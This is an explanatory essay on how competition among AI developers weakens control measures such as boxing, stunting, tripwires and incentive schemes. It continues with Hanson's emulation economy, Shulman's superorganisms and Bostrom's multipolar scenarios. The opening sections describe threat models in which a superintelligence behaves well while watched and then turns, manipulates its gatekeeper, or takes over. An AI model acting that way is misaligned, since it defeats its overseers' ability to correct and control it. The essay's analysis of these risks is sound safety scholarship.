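# Competing superintelligent systems and the erosion of control measures

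## Control measures designed for a single leading project

A superintelligence is a machine whose general intelligence greatly exceeds that of humans. The control problem is how the builders of such a machine can make sure it acts as they intend. Proposed answers range from cutting the machine off from the internet to giving it goals that its makers would endorse, and almost all of them have drawbacks for the developer. A control measure is anything a developer does to keep an AI system safe that slows the developer down, makes the system less useful or costs money.

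Most early proposals assumed, often without saying so, that one project would reach superintelligence well ahead of the others and could take its time. But when developers are close together, a competitor may gain whatever advantage one of them gives up for safety. How much competition weakens control measures depends on what the measures are and how much developers give up by using them.

### Capability control and motivation selection

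Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides control methods into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Bostrom looked for such methods because he thought ordinary engineering caution would fail. Developers normally test a product in the laboratory and release it in stages, but a system capable of strategic planning could behave well while its makers were able to stop it, then change course once they no longer were.

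Boxing, the simplest form of capability control, means isolating a system so that it can affect the outside world only through narrow, monitored channels. A developer might put the computer inside a metal mesh that blocks radio signals, leave it without a network connection, and let it communicate only by typing text to a human gatekeeper. Bostrom thought physical isolation was easy to implement and unlikely to backfire. But a superintelligence might still persuade or trick the gatekeeper. Every restriction on the channel also makes the system less useful, and a completely isolated system would be useless.

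Incentive methods arrange an AI's environment so that cooperating serves the AI's own goals. In one of Bostrom's examples, the developer builds an AI that values secret strings of numbers, gives it one string at a time while it cooperates, and destroys the rest if it rebels. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the utility (the quantity it tries to maximize) it could ever obtain, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and all later ones, while cooperating carries a risk below 1%. Rebelling then offers at most 0.98 of the remaining utility. Cooperating offers slightly more, since the next string alone is worth over 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the AI cooperates. A looser version relies on laws, trading partners and the threat of penalties to restrain the AI, much as they restrain a wealthy charitable foundation.

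Stunting limits the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for instance by running it on slow hardware with little memory. The right amount is hard to choose, because an AI that is stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one that is stunted too much is just ordinary software.

A tripwire is a test that halts an AI system or project when it detects a danger sign. For example, a developer whose AI is not supposed to seek internet access might install a fake network port that triggers a shutdown as soon as the AI tries to use it. Bostrom pointed out that even a tripwire that works as designed adds no safety if managers impatient for progress switch the system back on, or make only a token change to avoid setting off the tripwire again. The same is true of a company policy to stop development at a certain level of danger.

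Motivation selection comes in four forms. The developer can write down goals or rules directly, give the system deliberately modest ambitions, or have it work out what people would want if they had thought about it long enough. The developer can also start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a software copy of a human brain, and make it more intelligent. If one of these approaches succeeded, the developer could lift many of the restrictions, but the research needed to get the goals right takes time. Bostrom regarded boxing, stunting and tripwires largely as auxiliary safeguards, useful mainly during a system's development. They are most valuable to a developer with enough time to find something better.

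### How much of a lead a project might have

Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a technological lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. A holder who did so would create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. The agency could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, or a democratic world republic. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems, or the groups that run them, have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Bostrom's 2014 book has a chapter on what a multipolar world might be like, but its earlier account of control methods mostly concerns a single system.

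Bostrom argues that the number of powers that emerge depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Intermediate speeds could produce either outcome, partly because a modest lead can widen. In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, after nine months the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and three months later it is strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month mark.

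To gauge realistic leads, he compared six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, among them the fission bomb, the first satellites and human spaceflight. The gaps between the leading superpower and its nearest follower were very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A cautious developer would have years to work with under the longest of these leads, but almost no time under the shortest.

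### The hidden assumption

A developer can safely accept a slower or less useful system only if nobody else will field an unrestricted one in the meantime. Bostrom wrote that a radically stunted AI is safe, but that some other system could still set off an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle of machine self-improvement), perhaps slightly later. He also warned that projects in a close race may skimp on safeguards. Still, his condition for success was that control must work in the very first superintelligence. That is enough only if the first system, or its owners, can prevent an uncontrolled second one from doing the damage instead.

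*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, argues that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without making its full capacity safe to use, so an unconstrained AI will overtake the controlled one as soon as some other developer is less careful. The notes also suggest that a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one, or might at least help its owners reach a more stable situation before a rival arrives. That hope is reasonable for a developer with light restrictions and a long lead, but much less so for one with neither. In the discussion below the notes, a political scientist objected to how often the other participants wrote "we" and "us," arguing that politics always includes a "them" and that some states and agencies will be less careful than others even if none of them deliberately evades the controls.

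### Time, usefulness and money

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time, lost usefulness and extra money involved in making a system safe. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with the idea and Paul Christiano popularized the term; both were early writers on AI risk. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) drew matching distinctions by comparing a system with its rivals on date, performance and cost.

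The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives figures for these quantities from OpenAI's early language models. Turning GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions took about nine months of collecting examples, gathering human ratings and retraining, though with the tools in place a comparable effort later took about three. By a rough guess, the work cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Lost usefulness is harder to measure, but one can express it as the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If a safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match an unrestricted model, the tax is 100%.

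These costs weigh on a developer even without competitors. Delay forgoes sales, and customers pay less for a weaker product. It follows that a company may abandon a safeguard for reasons that have nothing to do with a race. A rival close behind nevertheless makes each cost heavier:

- **Time lost** comes straight off the lead.
- **Usefulness lost** matters less when the customer's only alternative is to have no such system at all. Once a rival offers an unrestricted one, customers can compare and leave. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive in a market where switching is cheap. A developer that relies on its own AI for research also pays twice, since a weaker assistant delays the next system.
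- **Money spent** on safety is money not spent on computing power and staff. A developer far ahead can absorb the difference, whereas in a close race the same sum may decide who finishes first.

Some safety work improves the product. On average, human evaluators preferred a version of OpenAI's instruction-following model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the unmodified GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Competition encourages this kind of work but discourages measures that make a product later, weaker or more expensive than what others offer.

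If a control measure takes two months, a developer with a two-year lead still has 22 months left and could adopt ten more such measures without losing first place. A developer with a three-month lead has one month left. A second measure would put it a month behind, and even a five-week overrun on the first would lose it the lead. During the remaining lead, the only system at that level is a controlled one. Twenty-two months might be enough time to develop better methods or negotiate with rivals, but one month probably would not. Among Bostrom's six historical gaps, a two-month delay would have reversed the order in one case (human spaceflight), halved the lead in two, and made little difference in the other three.

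If the rival adopts the same measure, however, the lead stays at three months. A measure hurts a developer competitively when it burdens that developer and not others. Developers' beliefs about their rivals also matter. As Bostrom recalled, the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly had they not wrongly thought that Germany might be close to having one.

### Three routes of erosion

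Competition can undo a control measure in at least three ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

A developer may choose to drop a control measure to keep up with a rival. For example, managers might restart a system after a tripwire has fired because a rival makes them impatient. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analyze this kind of choice in a formal race model. In real cases the motive is often hard to establish, since the same managers might want revenue or doubt that the danger is real. Evidence that they would have kept the measure if the rival had been further behind, or had accepted it too, would strengthen the case that competition was the cause.

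Even if no developer changes its policy, those that use a control measure may lose ground to those that do not, and so account for a smaller share of the AI in use. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. The paper cautions that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other respects.

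Finally, AI systems may replace the people who exercise control. Someone has to read the messages that come out of a box and work out why a tripwire fired. If rivals hand such work to AI and move faster as a result, a careful developer may feel obliged to do the same. The written procedure can then remain unchanged even though people no longer make any of the judgments it calls for. AI could similarly replace workers and officials outside the laboratory, whose cooperation companies and governments now need.

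Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a single developer makes a binding promise to keep a control measure, the measure becomes harder to abandon, but the developer may also lose ground faster to rivals that promised nothing. A rule that binds every developer could address both problems without settling who, or what, checks compliance.

### Why several AI powers might still be safer

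In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar outcome despite these pressures. They suppose that each new advanced AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler, whereas if a large population of systems survives, about ten percent of them will be advocates for humanity. People might also retain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics, even when most of the AI systems are indifferent to them. However, long wars among AI powers could make humanity a civilian casualty, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a high enough risk of such conflict might reverse their conclusion.

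Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model when a single winner would emerge. In the simplest version, the first powerful AI tries to disable the second before it can protect itself. The first succeeds if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defense. If the lag averages 60, the attack time 6 and the defense time 3, in any unit of time, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 and the attack time 30, with the same defense time, the probability falls to about 0.3%. Shorter lags therefore make a single winner less likely, which they consider safer, but also make control measures harder to keep.

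This tension is a problem for the thought experiment, which fixes the share of friendly systems at ten percent in both worlds. If close competition leads developers to skip the work that makes systems friendly, the share could be lower in the multipolar world. The argument also works only if each system turns out friendly or unfriendly more or less independently of the others. Developers who copy each other's training methods may produce systems with the same faults.

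A further argument for plurality is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, whereas a failing state in a divided world faces emigration, outside intervention and the example of more successful neighbors. Bostrom made this point but weighed it against a singleton's ability to prevent arms races, which a divided world may be unable to stop. Plurality would also allow the social version of incentive control, which cannot restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 13* reports that the economist Robin Hanson considers it more important for AI systems to share human institutions, and use them to keep the peace among themselves, than to have the right values. Bostrom, however, argued that while a balance of power might stop any one AI from taking over the world, each would still have some power to use for goals its makers never wanted.

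## Hanson's emulation economy: wages and population when workers can be copied

The economist Robin Hanson has described in unusual detail a possible world of many comparably capable artificial minds. These minds are emulations, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains that behave as the originals would and can be copied again. In his scenario, no single project takes over the world and most emulations honor their contracts, but their wages still fall to about the cost of running a copy. Economists call this a Malthusian condition, in which the population grows until the typical income barely covers the cost of staying alive.

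Bostrom counts copying a trusted person's brain as a form of motivation selection, so Hanson's scenario also suggests how well good motives would survive competition.

### Why copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that scientists learn to model small units of the brain, such as single cells, before anyone understands how intelligence works. They could then record the state and connections of every unit in a particular brain and run the resulting model on a computer. He compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. Each copy would have the original's skills without needing a childhood or training.

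Hanson's main example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to earn its own living. She has no strong feelings about having copies, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Suppose lawyers earn $40 an hour and running an emulation in conditions she finds tolerable costs $2 an hour. The copy could borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The lender profits and the copy prefers this life to none, so the lawyer keeps agreeing to more copies. Each copy slightly lowers the wage the next can earn, but copying remains worthwhile until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept.

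Other lawyers cannot prevent this fall in wages by refusing to copy themselves. If 99 emulated lawyers out of 100 insist on at least $30 an hour, the copies of the hundredth still bring the wage down to $2, and the other 99 lose their clients. A developer that keeps an expensive safeguard after its rivals have dropped theirs is in much the same position.

Hanson noted that wages fall only if there are too many willing emulations for them to collude, since a family of copies might centralize its decisions about copying to keep its price up. In an interview with Gizmodo, he broke the wage down into the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job. The training share can be tiny. If training one emulation costs $10 million and a million copies split the bill, each has to recover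 only $10.

Rare talent would not protect a worker either. In a passage from *The Age of Em* (2016), quoted in Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib, Hanson notes that the most skilled emulations can be just as plentiful as any others. Employers would therefore hire relatively more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today. In the same book, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people have been scanned and developers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds.

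### Poor workers in a rich economy

A standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, shows how each worker can become poor while total wealth grows enormously. Output Y depends on labor L, other capital K (factories, roads, tools) and the level of technology A:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labor, here one third and two thirds. In a competitive market, an hour of work earns what one more hour would add to output, which is (2/3) × A × (K/L)^(1/3). If technology and other capital stay fixed, the wage falls in proportion to the cube root of the workforce. For the wage to fall from $40 to a running cost of $2, a factor of 20, the workforce must grow by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000-fold. Output grows by 8,000 to the power of two thirds, or 400-fold. For an economy that begins with a million workers, the figures are:

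| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Hourly wage | $40 | $2 |
| Total wages per hour | $40 million | $16 billion |
| Income from other capital per hour | $20 million | $8 billion |
| Total output per hour | $60 million | $24 billion |

Suppose the original million workers were humans who owned the other capital in equal shares. Each would lose almost all of a $40 hourly wage, but their income from capital would rise from $20 to $8,000 an hour. Even someone who started with only 10 cents an hour from capital would then receive $40 and could stop working without a loss, if prices stayed the same. A human with no capital would be left with $2 an hour, which is enough to run an emulation but may be too little for a person to live on.

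Adding capital would not stop the wage from falling to $2 if factories could build hardware fast enough. If the stock of other capital also grew tenfold, the workforce would have to grow 80,000-fold before the wage fell that far.

The same formula can separate the effect of competition from the effect of cheap copying. Suppose one company owned every emulation, collected all their wages and made as many copies as maximized its profit. Each extra worker would add only two thirds of the going wage to the company's revenue, because it would also lower the wage of all the others. The company would therefore stop copying when the wage fell to $3, because an extra copy would then bring in just the $2 it cost to run. So most of the fall from $40 would happen without any competition among copiers, as long as the monopolist wanted profit. But a monopolist or a world government could choose to stop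 at $30 and stick to it, which the lawyer with rivals could not do.

### From helping workers to replacing them

Wages have mostly risen as machines improved over the past two centuries, and a theory that predicts their collapse has to explain why. In Hanson's growth model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), machines can both complement human labor and substitute for it. Different jobs complement each other, so doing one better makes the others more valuable, but within a single job a machine and a person are substitutes. His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the example of the mass-produced car, which raised the pay of machinists and car designers and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands.

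In the 2001 model, a machine able to do a human's job at first costs more per hour than the human, so nobody builds one. As ordinary computers become cheaper, firms buy more of them, which raises output per person, and wages rise in proportion. Eventually the falling cost of a machine worker meets the rising human wage. From then on, investors add machine workers whenever these would earn more than they cost, which ties the wage to the price of computers. If that price halves every two years and interest rates stay constant, wages do too. A $40 wage would reach $2 in just under nine years.

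A more detailed version of the model ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have in them, and machines first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Suppose the advantage is only three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year. Hanson argued in 2008 that emulations might cause an especially abrupt change, because their relative abilities on most tasks would be close to those of humans. Once they were cheap enough for one job, they would be nearly cheap enough for many others.

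Hanson also used the 2001 model to estimate how fast such an economy would grow. He assumed that technology in general improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine workers, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months, mostly because the workforce becomes cheaper as fast as computers do. He considered this estimate conservative. Raising the assumed income shares of labor, computers and other capital by a fifth reduces the doubling time to less than six months.

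His later estimates predict much faster growth and rely more on history. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering and every 900 years under farming, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Farming therefore grew some 250 times as fast as hunting and gathering, and industry some 60 times as fast as farming. From this Hanson predicted that the next economy would double in a week to a month, although dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. In *The Age of Em* he settled on a few weeks, partly because of how quickly factories can already produce their own mass in new equipment. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third. The 18-month figure depends less on such a pattern, but it assumes that capital and machine workers can be produced instantly.

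### Who gains, and what happens to ordinary people

Owners of capital gain most clearly. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, the wealth of people who own real estate, or businesses that build and supply the machines, would grow about as fast as the economy. The people whose emulations are copied most would also do well in a sense. If scanning is expensive at first, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every type of job, because they would have more experience than latecomers and a proven record. Hanson estimated in 2016 that most wages would go to about 1,000 clans, each consisting of all the copies of one original human. Each copy would be poor, though not hungry or in pain. Hanson compared the original's choice to be copied to that of parents who prefer children to a life of leisure.

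Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living. Hanson expects their share of the world's wealth to fall while its total value rises quickly, and suggests that they might live like today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill. Since 1994 he has advised people to own assets other than their ability to work. By the calculation above, a small amount of capital might be enough, but people with none would get nothing from the boom unless somebody gave it to them. Hanson recommended taxing emulations and compensating the losers rather than banning copying, but admitted that governments often fail to find such bargains.

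The comparison with retirees is weak in one respect, because workers respect pensions partly in the expectation of drawing one, and no emulation expects to become a biological human. But emulations would also retire in Hanson's scenario, running slowly and cheaply once their minds had become inflexible, and would then want their own savings protected. He also argued that groups who trade and live together rarely go to war, and that fear of who would be next keeps short people from murdering tall people in their sleep. That argument is strongest while humans and emulations still need each other.

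Differences in speed would make it harder for humans to look after their interests. A typical emulation in *The Age of Em* runs at about 1,000 times human speed. If a human committee took a week to approve a request, the wait would feel like about 19 years to such an emulation. Hanson expected a fast economy to push aside slow human committees and regulators, so humans could lose their political influence as well as their wages.

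### How selection changes the emulations

Few people today would work for a bare living. Hanson concluded that today's typical values would limit how far wages could fall if those values persisted, but he expected them to become less common. Each fall in wages favors the copies that still find life worthwhile, and a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child inherits its parents'. Lenders would speed up this shift by seeking capable people with unusual or adaptable values, who would be most likely to repay.

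Hanson expected selection to favor emulations that earn the highest long-term return on their wealth and spend it on new copies, new skills or just enough rest to stay productive. Those that copied themselves as often as possible would run out of money. In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies do most of the work, each existing for a task of perhaps an hour before it ends or retires. Emulations would come to take this lightly, much as a person regards a forgotten evening. Working days last about 12 subjective hours, and children are rare.

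Selection among emulations is the most worrying part of the scenario for someone who wants to control artificial minds. A developer might choose a person with excellent motives and emulate them perfectly. But if other developers scan other people, the market determines whose copies make up most of the population, and it favors those who produce the most per dollar. The typical motives can therefore change even if no emulation changes its mind or breaks a rule.

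It is less certain how far selection would change emulated workers. Hanson thinks the brain's complexity would prevent emulations from losing major human capacities, though their interest in art, sex or parenting might weaken. Caplan objected in another Econlib (2016) post that selection would go much further than most of the book allows. He argued that investors who could copy anyone would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson himself had suggested in 2008 that trillions of copies of a few very docile minds might dominate. Such workers would be easy for their employers to control, but not for anyone else.

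### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that copying might eventually end the competition. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group would have an advantage at work. Human productivity varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save the state of a member at its best, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output several times on tasks shorter than an hour. A superorganism could also try a training method on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Emulations that cared about their survival would resist deletion. In a market where wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even a modest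 advantage would let superorganisms outbid such emulations for the computers they needed to keep running.

The same loyalty could make agreements enforceable. Two distrustful countries that want to ban a dangerous technology each fear that the other will cheat and that its inspectors will steal secrets. Shulman proposed inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, all messages would be short and public, and the inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting what they had seen. If enough superorganisms joined, the coalition could become a singleton, which could limit copying and end the Malthusian competition.

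Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are hard to maintain at large scale. Families and firms achieve more unity than nations. Copies that adapt to different jobs drift apart, and an organization that keeps resetting them to a common state loses what they have learned. He thought that property rights and contracts could provide most of the same gains, since an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay. He concluded that organizations would be at most somewhat larger than today's.

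This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would grow until one covered the world. It is less effective against the inspection scheme, in which each side only has to trust a few of its own copies for a short time. But that scheme might come too late. Shulman warned that in the meantime, competitors would be under great pressure to try risky alterations to their own minds, and that by then selection might have produced a population with quite inhuman values, which the singleton would protect. He suggested carefully shaping the character of the earliest emulations, which would require their developers to have time to spare.

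### If emulations do not come first

Hanson's scenario depends on emulation arriving before other forms of human-level AI. In 2016 he estimated from past progress that ordinary AI research would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations appeared. That now looks doubtful, because AI has since advanced much faster than his estimate implied and nobody has emulated a human brain.

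The wage argument does not depend on brain emulation. The 2001 model covers any machine that can do a person's job, and Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning technology that can replace human workers in every task. The essay estimates, as a personal guess rather than a model output, that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

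The account of selection changes more for AI systems. An AI system's owner can copy it without asking whether it would find the life worth living, so the lawyer's minimum wage no longer applies and only the running cost remains. The system also may not start with human motives for competition to wear down. But buyers would still choose among systems by price and usefulness, and the best-selling systems would still make up most of the population.

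### Limits on copying

Governments might forbid copying or set a minimum wage for copies. Hanson has argued since 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow copying. He added in 2008 that the profits from cheap machine workers would quickly create a black market wherever enforcement was weak. In *The Age of Em* he accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but only with extensive surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage.

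Shulman gave a military version of the argument. If economies can double in weeks, a country that restricts copying soon faces a rival with overwhelming wealth and weapons, and may lift its restrictions to avoid falling so far behind. This argument depends heavily on the speed of growth. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so a country that waited would have no time to reconsider. Under Hanson's conservative estimate of a doubling every 18 months, an economy grows by 59% in a year, against about 4% for one that still doubles every 16 years. At that rate, a country could restrict copying for a year or so without becoming helpless, and might use the time to negotiate a common rule.

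Hanson also opposed delay because computers would keep improving while governments held emulation back, so the first emulations would be faster and cheaper to copy when they arrived. That would make the transition more sudden and give the earliest copies a bigger advantage over others. This is a serious objection to simply waiting, but it has less force against a delay in which people broaden the ownership of capital or learn how to choose and test the first emulations.

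### Work that stays scarce

Wages might also hold up if machines could not do some work, or people did not want them to. In Hanson's 2001 model, human wages rise along with total output if work reserved for humans keeps a 5% share in production, for example because people like being served by a real person. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages can also keep rising if the human advantage has no upper limit and grows quickly enough as machines move up the ranking of jobs.

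*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) later examined that second condition more closely. It divides work into small tasks of varying complexity and has machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and their wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they may fall sooner if automation outpaces capital growth.

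*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them, and labor's share of total income approaches zero. This is close to Hanson's rule that a worker earns what a machine replacement would cost. Wages could remain comfortable even as labor's share vanished if replacing a person takes a lot of computing power that is valuable elsewhere, but not if computing power becomes cheap enough.

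Epoch AI accepts that new technology might raise wages for many years after machines can do every job, but expects progress to slow eventually, while land and energy remain scarce. Demand from machines could then raise the price of land that now grows food. The $40 an hour earned by the small investor in the example above would also buy less. The essay rejects the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, because people who gain from trade can still earn too little to eat.

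Korinek and Suh also mention that society might reserve some tasks for people even when machines could do them, such as parts of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. This would protect wages and also keep people in some roles that exercise control over others, such as judge and lawmaker. But a city that required human judges would get verdicts later than a neighboring city that didn't, and businesses that wanted faster verdicts could move to the neighboring city.

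## Bostrom's 2014 chapter on a world with many superintelligent systems

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts from Hanson's emulation economy and asks what else might happen if several superintelligent powers existed at once. Some people hope such powers would keep each other in check, so their makers would not have to control each one perfectly. Bostrom thinks the resulting society might be neither attractive nor lasting.

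For much of the chapter, Bostrom assumes that regulation is light, property is well protected and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly. He chose this case because he could analyze it with standard economics, not because he thought it was the most likely. Several of his conclusions change if one of these assumptions is false.

### Horses, wages and Cowen's objection

Carriages and plows at first made horses more productive. Cars and tractors later replaced horses, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the surplus horses to meatpackers. Machines have so far raised human wages on the whole, but the history of the horse suggests that a technology can complement workers for a long time and then replace them. If digital workers became cheaper and better at nearly every job, wages would fall to the cost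 of running them, as in Hanson's model, and people with no other income could starve.

The horse population later recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure. Bostrom thought people might likewise pay extra for human athletes, artists or leaders, and that a concert audience might want a performer who consciously experiences the music. But he was unsure how common such tastes would be. Demand for real horses would probably fall further if somebody sold a mechanical horse that ate hay and looked, felt and behaved like a real one, and digital performers might match human ones just as closely.

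The economist Tyler Cowen takes the opposite view in a talk quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's notes on this part of the chapter. He thinks smart machines will always complement people. His example is a doctor he heard describe her real role as closer to that of a therapist, friend and motivational coach. He expects people who work well with machines to become extremely rich and employ others in well-paid personal services.

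Cowen's view may be closer to Bostrom's than it seems. Cowen's doctor keeps her job if patients want encouragement from a human, which is the kind of niche Bostrom allows for. If they would accept it from a machine, her pay would again depend on what the machine costs. Cowen also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people can always gain by trading whatever they do least badly. In an endnote, Bostrom imagines that employers would still hire humans, but at one cent an hour. If an hour's work makes a person eat two cents' worth of extra food, working leaves that person poorer.

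### Who owns the machines

Unlike horses, people own capital. Capital owners have long received about 30% of world income and workers about 70%. If machines that fully replace workers count as capital, the owners' share would rise to nearly 100% of a far larger total. Humanity as a whole could become enormously rich without earning any wages.

But many people own nothing. Bostrom noted that 30% of the population in Denmark and Sweden reported negative wealth, often because of student loans or credit card debt. People with a share in an invested pension fund would do well. A pension scheme that pays retirees from current workers' contributions could run out of money unless the government funded it another way.

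Governments could afford to help if output grew enough. An annual pension of $90,000 for 7 billion people would cost $630 trillion, about ten times world output when Bostrom wrote. World output grew about 19-fold in the twentieth century. After two more centuries of growth at that rate, the pension would take about 3% of output, and an intelligence explosion might produce that growth much sooner.

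Such a policy assumes that humans still control the government. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* observed that many people believe everyone should have a vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. A society in which a digital citizen can pay for a million copies of itself would have to give up at least one of these principles. Denying digital minds the vote would keep them from outvoting humans, but it would be hard to justify if those minds were conscious.

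Bostrom also doubted that people would earn as much on their capital as machines did, because an investor with both skill and money can do better than one with money alone. Suppose people start with 99% of all capital and earn 10% a year on it, while machines start with 1% and earn 20%, and everyone reinvests everything. After a century, people would own less than 2% of the total, though their holdings would have grown almost 14,000-fold. If the control problem had been completely solved, a person could have a loyal machine manage the money and earn the higher return. Without that solution, people's share of the economy would gradually shrink even if no machine attacked them.

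That decline would be comfortable only while the law continued to protect human property. Shulman pointed out that if digital society runs a thousand times faster than human life, a person who hopes to live another 50 years needs that society's political order to last through 50,000 years of its history. Even with only a 0.01% risk of a catastrophic upheaval in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be less than 1%.

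### Newcomers who draw on a common pool

The human population grew about a thousandfold over the past 9,000 years, and for most of that time typical incomes stayed near subsistence. Living standards rose only when economic growth began to outpace population growth. Bostrom considered today's low birth rates in rich countries a temporary exception. Human desires evolved before birth control, and communities that encourage large families, such as the Hutterites, are growing rapidly. Biology limits how fast humans can reproduce, but a population of software could double in minutes.

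Bostrom used a simple model of clans to show how property might limit the damage. A clan that has as many offspring as it can eventually reaches a Malthusian condition, while a clan whose numbers grow more slowly than its wealth becomes richer per person. The second clan can stay rich as long as each clan supports its own offspring. If newcomers draw on a common pool instead, the second clan has to support other clans' offspring too, until, in the extreme case, everyone is equally poor. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already argued that a program guaranteeing a minimum income to freely copying emulations would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

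Redistribution may therefore be the only protection for people without capital, yet it could ruin everyone if it covered unlimited copies. A government would have to limit either who qualifies for it or who may make copies. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 18*, which covers the next part of the chapter, one participant proposed counting a person and all their copies as one citizen, with one vote and one basic income between them. Another replied that less efficient citizens would still have to defend their resources against more efficient ones, and that a power strong enough to remove that need would amount to a singleton.

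Settling space would not solve the problem either. A participant in the earlier discussion noted that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while population can grow exponentially. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of expansion, the volume would grow eightfold, but a population that doubled only once a century would grow about a thousandfold.

If population growth caught up with wealth, Bostrom imagined that most humans might live idly and very poorly on savings or subsidies, perhaps taking drugs to slow their metabolism and reduce their food bills. *Superintelligence 18* calls this unlikely, since people with some capital would do well unless they lost much of it to theft or manipulation, or their own numbers grew enormously. That seems right for the first few human generations, so the poverty Bostrom described would require either much more time or a failure of property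 rights.

### Workers whose employers can delete them

Most minds in such an economy would be digital, and Bostrom thought their welfare might be the most important thing about it. He doubted it would make much difference whether employers owned these workers or paid them. A free worker on a subsistence wage has nothing left after paying for necessities, and a slave's owner pays for the same necessities directly. If regulation pushed wages higher, investors could copy workers who would gladly give the surplus back.

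In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson objected that a low wage is not like slavery, since most people in history were poor but not slaves. Another comment called it fanciful that employers would select workers who donate their pay, since workers near subsistence have little to donate. But Bostrom was considering the case in which a rule had raised their pay. Even if every employer complied with a minimum wage, it could fail to help digital workers if employers could choose which minds to copy.

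As in Hanson's scenario, many of these workers would exist only briefly. Businesses could delete a worker whenever it grew tired or demand fell. A shop assistant might need to remember new information for only 20 minutes. Each copy might wake with memories of years of training, a holiday and a rousing speech, and feel eager to work.

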